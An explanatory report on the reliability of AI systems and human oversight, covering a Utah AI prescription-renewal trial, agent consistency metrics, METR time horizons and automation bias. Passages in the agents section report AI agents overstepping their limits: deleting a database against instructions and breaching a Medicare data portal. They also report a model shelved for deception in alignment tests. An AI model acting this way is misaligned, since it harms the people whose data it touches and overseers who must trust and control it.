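The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because second doctors reviewed only the disagreements, so their opinions could raise the rate but never lower it. In a fairer check, they would also have reviewed some of the renewals that the first doctor had approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged the cases from information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss a mistake in the patient's history. The state has since started an independent review.

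About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that no one had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's own analyses found that disagreements between doctors and the software posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

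The trial has progressed slowly. The software completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. The trial was still in phase 1 after seven months, so its results so far are for software with a doctor approving each decision.

The phases are also small for the risks involved. If 1,250 renewals caused no serious harm, that would only rule out a rate of serious harm above about 1 in 400. Spread evenly over 190 medicines, 1,250 renewals is fewer than seven per medicine. The design also depends on problems showing up quickly, but a patient who takes an unsuitable drug for months may be harmed long after the review and treated at a hospital that never tells Doctronic.

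In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the trial's immediate suspension, having learned of the trial only after it started. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good defense of phase 1 but not of the later phases. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. In October, the state approved three more health trials that could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

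### Putting the evidence together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with an overall claim, divides that claim into smaller ones, and links each of those to evidence and assumptions.

Airliner manufacturers similarly combine several kinds of evidence. They work out how each function could fail, follow stricter development rules for software whose failure would be catastrophic, and test the aircraft on the ground and in the air. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines report faults, and regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet.

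Aurora, an American driverless-truck company, completed a safety case before it began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025. The case divides the claim that the trucks are acceptably safe into five parts: that they drive well, respond safely to faults, improve with experience, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy company. The first two parts rest mainly on test results, the third on monitoring, and the last on evidence about how the company works. Dividing the claim this way makes it easier to see when the evidence for one part is weak, which a single published crash rate can hide.

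Critics object that people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with the 27 programs, has argued that this encourages them to look for evidence that supports the claim and overlook evidence against it. She would rather have engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe.

The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is the usual example of a flawed safety case. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board, about a year after engineers had finished the safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the safety case as paperwork and misjudged the fire hazard that probably caused the crash.

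Defenders of safety cases reply that a bad written argument is easier to challenge than an unwritten one. Haddon-Cave could trace the errors partly because the documents existed, and he recommended making safety cases shorter and clearer rather than abolishing them. Reviewers can also look for reasons why each claim might be false, which answers much of Leveson's objection. But the reply holds only if those reviewers are independent, can see the underlying data and can stop the system from being used.

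It also helps to decide in advance what would count as failure, as the developers of the eye-disease software IDx-DR did. Utah's review plan lists what to measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum score. Officials could therefore see a score such as 91% and only then decide whether it was good enough.

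## How reliable are today's AI agents?

An AI agent can complete a task once and fail at it the next time, even if the request and the software are identical. Most agents run on language models, which produce text piece by piece and usually choose each piece partly at random. A different choice early on can lead the agent to open another web page or edit another file, which may change everything it does afterward. Users can turn off this randomness in some models, but tiny rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic can still change a choice.

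A single accuracy score doesn't show this variation. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's AI agent that approves the same refund request only three times out of five, so two customers with identical claims could get opposite answers.

### A score for consistency

To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, work out the share of runs that succeed (*p*), and average a simple formula over all the tasks:

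outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. If the agent succeeds half the time, the score is (2 × 0.5 − 1)², or 0. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the score is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. The refund request, approved in three of five runs, scores 0.04.

The formula scores repeatable failure as highly as repeatable success because it is meant to measure consistency separately from accuracy. An agent that always fails at the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, since its users can learn to give those tasks to someone else.

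With five runs per task, an inconsistent agent looks slightly more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because on some tasks its runs would mostly have the same result by luck.

### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two existing sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings.

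| Concern | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Whether results, steps and costs stayed the same |
| Robustness | Reworded each request five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats | Success compared with undisturbed runs |
| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was | Whether confidence matched success and was lower for failures |
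| Safety | Had a language model check the runs for broken rules | How often the agent broke rules, and how much harm that did |

Accuracy rose a great deal over 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured.

Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably in recent models, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents coped well when a tool failed or a data format changed. Many still did worse when someone reworded the request, even though a broken tool seems like the harder problem.

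Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

Better calibration did not always help users find errors. On GAIA, agents had not become noticeably better at reporting lower confidence when they failed, and some of the newest were worse than earlier ones.

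The study covers only two benchmarks, and each model used one set of supporting software on each. Turning the randomness down may have made some agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. On the airline test, the Princeton team used only 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. That gives 130 ordinary runs per model. Even if none of those runs had done serious harm, the zero-failure rule would exclude only serious-harm rates above about 1 in 43. Repeated runs of one task are also weaker evidence than runs of different tasks.

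The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have since overtaken. The results are good evidence about the trend up to mid-2026, but they don't measure today's best agents.

The measures have already spread to other fields. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends them for agents in finance, with two changes that make them more useful for deciding whether to delegate. It reports the results separately, so that good robustness can't hide poor consistency, and it requires testers to set minimum scores before the runs begin.

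### How errors add up

Agents often work through many steps, and a small error rate per step can become a large one per task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent and every step has to be right, the chance of completing 20 steps is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To complete a 20-step task 99% of the time, an agent could fail on only about one step in 2,000.

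Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. A coding agent can run a test, see that it fails and repair the mistake. If it fixes half its errors, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 82% to about 90%. Errors can also cluster. Suppose an agent misunderstands 1% of its tasks and gets all 20 steps wrong in those, but makes no other mistakes. Its steps are still right 99% of the time, but it completes 99% of its tasks instead of 82%.

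The same issue arises when an agent repeats whole tasks. Two agents can both average a 90% success rate even if one has a 90% chance of succeeding on every task, while the other always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the remaining one.

| Result | 90% chance on every task | A tenth of tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
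| Tasks that succeed in all five runs | 59% | 90% |
| Tasks that succeed at least once in five runs | 99.999% | 90% |

An agent whose results vary between attempts at the same task is better when a failed attempt does little harm and success is easy to recognize. For example, OpenAI's system could make several attempts at a problem in the AtCoder final. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a given task is better for issuing refunds, where the first answer takes effect. A company can test this agent to find the tasks it always fails, then keep those for its staff. It can't do that with the inconsistent agent, because a task that succeeded in testing may fail next time.

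Measurements suggest that real agents fall between these extremes. The American nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. With an even chance of success on every task, GPT-5 would have had the same result six times in a row on only about 3% of them. Much of its failure was therefore systematic, and a simple compounding formula would give a wrong estimate of its reliability.

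### Longer tasks at 50% and 80% success

METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, then fits a curve that relates this human time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

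GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. A manager who delegated two-hour tasks based on the first figure should have expected about half of them to fail. Even with 25-minute tasks, one in five would fail.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. This estimate is more exact than the data can support, but it shows how quickly tasks must get shorter as the required success rate rises.

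Later models can handle much longer tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed within three months, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally, because the test has few very long tasks and the estimates of how long those take humans are often guesses. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

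Cotra writes that, of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

The estimates also depend on the statistical methods used. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modeling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

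*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes them from a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, but its staff found none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

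### What a fair human baseline requires

A time horizon is only as good as the human times behind it. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines used to judge AI models and found that many were too weak or too poorly documented to support claims about who did better. Their recommendations come down to a few requirements:

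- define which people the baseline represents, such as experts or the general public, and recruit enough of them
- give people and AI systems the same tasks, instructions and scoring
- control for effort, including time limits, pay and access to tools
- report the uncertainty in the difference between people and AI, with enough detail for others to check it

METR's test meets several of these conditions. Its human participants are professionals in software, machine learning or computer security with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. But they start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

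METR also calculates the human time for most tasks from successful attempts only. If five people try a task and three give up, the average time of the two who finished makes the task look easier than it was. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), counting failed human attempts raised the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's figures are better evidence about the speed of progress than about what an agent can do today.

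There is no similar baseline for consistency. The Princeton study compares models with each other, so a low score doesn't show that an agent is less consistent than an airline employee. People vary too, and formulas have often beaten experts, partly because they weigh the same facts the same way every time. To test this fairly, researchers would need to give employees the same request several times without their noticing, perhaps by changing the customer's name and waiting a few weeks.

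### Agents at work

Companies have begun to publish results on how agents perform in the companies' own work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An average of these results would be a poor guide to how agents perform on either kind of task.

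Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both statements can be true, because an agent can complete some tasks that would take a person several days and still fail at more than half of the shorter ones it attempts by itself.

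In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from models' general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of ordinary office work, but it doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong, because the estimates are extrapolations and the two sets of figures cover different tasks.

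The newest models have the same difficulty. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six of them, including the two in the title, on its own staff's tasks, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

Failing to finish a task is often harmless, but some agents have done damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a working database despite instructions not to. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the best-known case, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June. The government did not hear about it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable",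 according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

These cases show that harmful failures happen outside tests and that months can pass before the people affected find out. Like the near misses that airlines report to NASA, they don't give a failure rate.

Testing can also stop a model before it reaches the public. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

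### Will more capable agents be more reliable?

Many people expect agents to become more reliable as models improve, and at the limit they must be right, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. The formula for outcome consistency implies that an agent with an average success rate of *a* can't score lower than (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.16 at 70% success, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

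Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for perfect accuracy but consider it of little practical use, because agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. The second reason is less persuasive for a company delegating a fixed job, such as handling insurance claims. Harder benchmarks don't make the claims harder, so a better model should handle more of them correctly.

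METR's results support this optimistic view. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher success rates. OpenAI reports that its agents are taking on more complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. In the Princeton tests, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were generally more reliable than other models.

GPT-5 had an 80% chance of completing a 25-minute task. If its success curve kept the same shape but shifted toward longer tasks, a model with a 99% chance on that task would have a 50% horizon of about 117 hours, 51 times GPT-5's. Reaching that level would take about two years if horizons double every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. Reaching 99.9% would take about another 16 months, as would each further tenfold cut in failures. Fithian's findings suggest that the real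 curve is less regular than this, so the calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast.

The calculation also assumes that the last few failures have the same causes as the earlier ones. The evidence against the optimistic view comes mainly from failures that do not seem to become less common as models become more capable. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, and some new models were worse than earlier ones at recognizing their own errors. GPT-6.1 Astra was advanced enough for OpenAI to plan its release, but it failed the company's alignment tests.

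People give more capable agents more work and wider access. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose output a person reviews, but unacceptable if it acts alone. As agents improve, their owners are likely to drop some of those reviews and let them handle payments, medical records or live software. If an agent's failure rate falls to a tenth but its owner gives it 20 times as many tasks, the number of failures doubles.

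## Does keeping a person in charge make decisions more reliable?

Organizations that doubt a system's reliability often have a person review its decisions. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 30% of its errors but also overturns 1% of its correct decisions. Out of 10,000 decisions, the system gets 200 wrong. The reviewer corrects 60 of those but overturns 98 correct ones, which leaves 238 errors (about 2.4%), 38 more than the system would have made alone.

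Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then:

joint error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if:

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

A system with a 2% error rate makes 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so a reviewer reduces errors only if they are more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. A reviewer who is only 30 times as likely to do so would make this system less accurate, but would improve one with an error rate above about 3.2%.

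| System's error rate | Error rate with this reviewer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9% |
| 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |

The formula counts all errors as equally harmful, but often they aren't. This reviewer removes 60 errors and adds 98, so the review is worthwhile if the removed errors are, on average, more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the added ones. A pharmacist who blocks fatal overdoses but sometimes delays a correct prescription easily meets that condition.

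### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In October 2026 the same team released *AutoAnalysis*, a larger analysis limited to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It drew on 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results included a test of the AI alone. The figures below are differences in average performance, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

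| Person with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Whichever was better alone, the person or the AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

People performed better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. A study that compares only assisted and unassisted people can therefore show that the AI helps without showing that the person improves on what the AI would do alone.

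The 2024 results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments with the same design, people working alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

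These are averages over very different tasks, most of them set up for research. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the two analyses reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

Adding a person's judgment can also fail to improve a model's predictions. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* reports that a model predicted which emergency patients would be admitted with 86.7% accuracy. When the researchers added the nurses' predictions, accuracy was 86.2%.

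### Nurses and misleading predictions

Average results can hide how well people do when the system is wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses (*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, AI Frontiers, 2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, with vital signs annotated by the AI, or with both the estimate and the annotations. The researchers compared concern for patients who had emergencies with concern for those who did not.

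Participants separated the two groups 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Doing 100% worse means not telling the groups apart at all, and anything beyond that means worrying more about the wrong patients. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

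The study doesn't show that such a tool does harm on average. If each prediction were either as good as the best in the study or as bad as the worst, the tool would improve the nurses' judgment as long as at least about 65% of its predictions were good. But the nurses failed as a safeguard against bad predictions. They got some of these cases wrong after seeing a misleading prediction, even though they had handled them easily without AI. A hospital that measured only how well its nurses judge patients without AI would badly overestimate how many of the AI's errors they would catch.

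### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to keep the two judgments separate. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers used existing data to calculate how every possible pair of people would have done with this procedure. They did not run it live. The ten datasets held more than 41,000 judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. The procedure beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

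The gain came from disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases. The table uses the published averages to estimate how many disagreements per 100 total cases would end in a correct decision.

| Who settles the disagreement | AI was right (21 cases) | AI was wrong (13 cases) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person, without seeing it | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
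| Nobody: the AI's answer stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right. The tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with it 71% of the time. However, the last row shows that always accepting the AI's answer would have done just as well on these averages. There is a strong case for using the procedure instead of ordinary advice, but whether it is better than full delegation depends on the task. For book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, a second human opinion is valuable. For fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so a human tiebreaker was little better than chance.

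The procedure also takes more staff time, because it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most experienced staff for that role.

### Too much trust and too little

Timing may partly explain why the nurses followed bad predictions while many people in the ten datasets rejected good advice. In some of the datasets, people answered before they saw the AI's answer, and people tend to stick with an answer they have already given.

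Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students watched instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that flagged most events but missed a few. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In a 2023 study led by Thomas Dratsch, very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when a suggestion they believed came from an AI was right, and 46% when it was wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, found that people relied too much on AI, especially in hard decisions and after repeated use. Common kinds of explanation for the AI's advice reduced over-reliance in easy decisions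 but not in hard ones, perhaps because people can check an explanation only if they already roughly know the answer.

People can also lose trust in an algorithm too quickly. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's, and paid them according to the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They judged its mistakes more harshly than a person's. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

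Automation bias leads reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors, and distrust leads them to overturn a larger share of correct decisions.

Reviewers can also lose the skills they need. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics adopted AI to 22.4% afterwards. Patients or workloads may also have changed, so the study suggests but does not prove that using AI weakened the doctors' skills.

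In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Bainbridge cited research suggesting that their attention fades within about half an hour. Taking over requires more skill than routine work, because something unusual has happened, but the operator has had little practice. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours about every 12 years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

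### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots to respond promptly to malfunctions in its safety assessment of the 737 MAX. The airliner had software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it used only one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another false reading triggered it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

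Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it within about four seconds. Regulators' guidance allowed such assumptions. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had reproduced only the movement, not the other alarms that a failed sensor could set off. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews faced a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings along with the MCAS movement. Boeing had also not explained MCAS in the pilots' manuals. A congressional committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic.

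The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. That crew landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, so crews recovered in one of the three known cases.

Such an assumption can greatly change the estimated crash rate. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million flights and an assessor expects one crew in 1,000 to mishandle it. The estimated crash rate is then one in a billion flights. If two crews in three mishandle it, the rate is one in 1.5 million, more than 600 times as high. Three cases are too few to measure the true share, but even at 9%, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, the crash rate would be about 90 times the estimate.

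Boeing's redesign made the aircraft less dependent on pilots' quick reactions. The new software compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes the nose down with more force than the pilots can overcome by pulling back. Regulators also required simulator training.

### When chess teams stopped winning

People kept working with chess programs, or engines, as the engines went from roughly equal to the best players to far better. Kasparov played the first well-known match between computer-assisted players in 1998. From 2005 to 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments admitted people, engines and any combination of the two. Two American amateurs with club-level ratings of 1685 and 1398 used three computers to win the first tournament, beating teams of strong grandmasters on the way, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle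 Chess Tournament* (2005).

*Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes Kasparov's conclusion from this that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) likewise states that the teams of those years outperformed both the best people and the best machines.

The games suggest a narrower lead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a stronger, later engine to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later engine's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the engines on the average size of their errors. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because some of the best engine games allowed more thinking time.

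The economist Tyler Cowen had promoted teams of people and chess engines as a model for future work. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages* (2013) reported his view that these teams had generally been better than engines alone in 90-minute games around 2008, but that this was increasingly no longer true. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine finished first and the best team with a human member came third. Kasparov still believed that year that a good operator could add something. In Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), Cowen wrote that engines had been too strong for people to help for years, and that a program now chose which engine to follow. The teams' lead seems to have ended between 2008 and 2017, but there were too few tournaments to give an exact date.

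*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) explains why a person's contribution that once helped can become harmful. As the engine improves, the person has fewer chances to replace a bad move with a better one but can still replace a good move with a worse one. In the formula at the start of this section, *e* approaches zero while *f* stays the same. For a time, people could still contribute by choosing and configuring engines, which took different skills from playing chess well.

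Even a much stronger chess engine isn't better in every position. *Modeling the Centaur* paired a top engine with a program trained to imitate human players, and found that a chess expert could identify only a small part of each program's relative advantages. A weaker partner may therefore have advantages that nobody can reliably identify.

### When to overrule a system

A reviewer needs to know how often the system is wrong when they disagree with it. In the opening example, the reviewer and the system disagree on 158 of 10,000 cases, and the system is wrong in 60 of them, or 38%. The disagreement is informative because it raises the chance that the system is wrong from 2% to 38%, but the system is still more likely to be right. As with the yes-or-no formulas that experts overruled, overriding reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than half of the disagreements. If it is wrong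 less often than that, a disagreement is a reason to look again or ask someone else.

A second opinion can be surprisingly powerful if it is independent. A person working separately would have to be right more than 98% of the time to justify overruling a system that is right 98% of the time. Suppose instead that two people, each with accuracy *h*, independently reach the same answer and the system gives the other one. They are more likely to be right if:

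(*h* / (1 − *h*))² > 49

That holds for any *h* above 87.5%, so two people who are each right slightly more than seven times in eight can justify overruling the system. In practice they need to be more accurate than that, because people often make mistakes on the same cases as the system. In the ten datasets, tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time.

Most of the bail judges described earlier would fail this test, and a few would pass. A reviewer's confidence is a poor way to tell whether they would pass. An organization can find out by recording the system's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the outcome, though in some fields nobody ever learns the outcome.

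### What a person can add

Most decisions, unlike chess moves, depend on information that isn't all in view. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposted an argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that human-machine teams had lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go, which was a bad sign for such teams in other fields. A commenter replied that games with full information and limited options are a poor guide to the rest of human work.

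The reply is right when the person knows something the system doesn't. A nurse may know that a patient has just vomited up a tablet, or a loan officer that an applicant's employer closed yesterday. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, such a fact can make the system's answer almost certainly wrong. A reviewer who merely weighs the same data differently has a much weaker case for overruling the system. The person's advantage also shrinks if staff can enter the new fact and run the system again.

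People can also stop a recurring fault, which is easier than catching every error. Suppose a bad update makes a system mishandle 5% of its 10,000 daily decisions. An auditor who checks 100 decisions a day and recognizes only 30% of the faulty ones has a 78% chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 95% chance by the end of the second. That auditor would miss most errors if asked to approve individual decisions, but could prevent thousands by getting the system switched off. The auditor needs the authority to have it switched off, and the organization needs another way to do the work in the meantime.

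The remaining argument for keeping a person in charge is that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable, as Berger and colleagues note. They also note that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A doctor who has to answer for a decision has a reason to take care, and a patient has someone to question or sue. This can justify human control even if the decisions are somewhat less accurate.

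But holding a person responsible is fair only if they had a realistic chance to prevent the harm. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and did not charge the company. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. There is also no evidence that a nominal human decision-maker gives victims a better remedy in nursing and related work, where AI agents are arriving. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review, found no study that had tested accountability or redress after an AI error. Responsibility can also rest with whoever builds the system or decides to use it, as it does with the manufacturer of IDx-DR.

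### Better ways to combine people and systems

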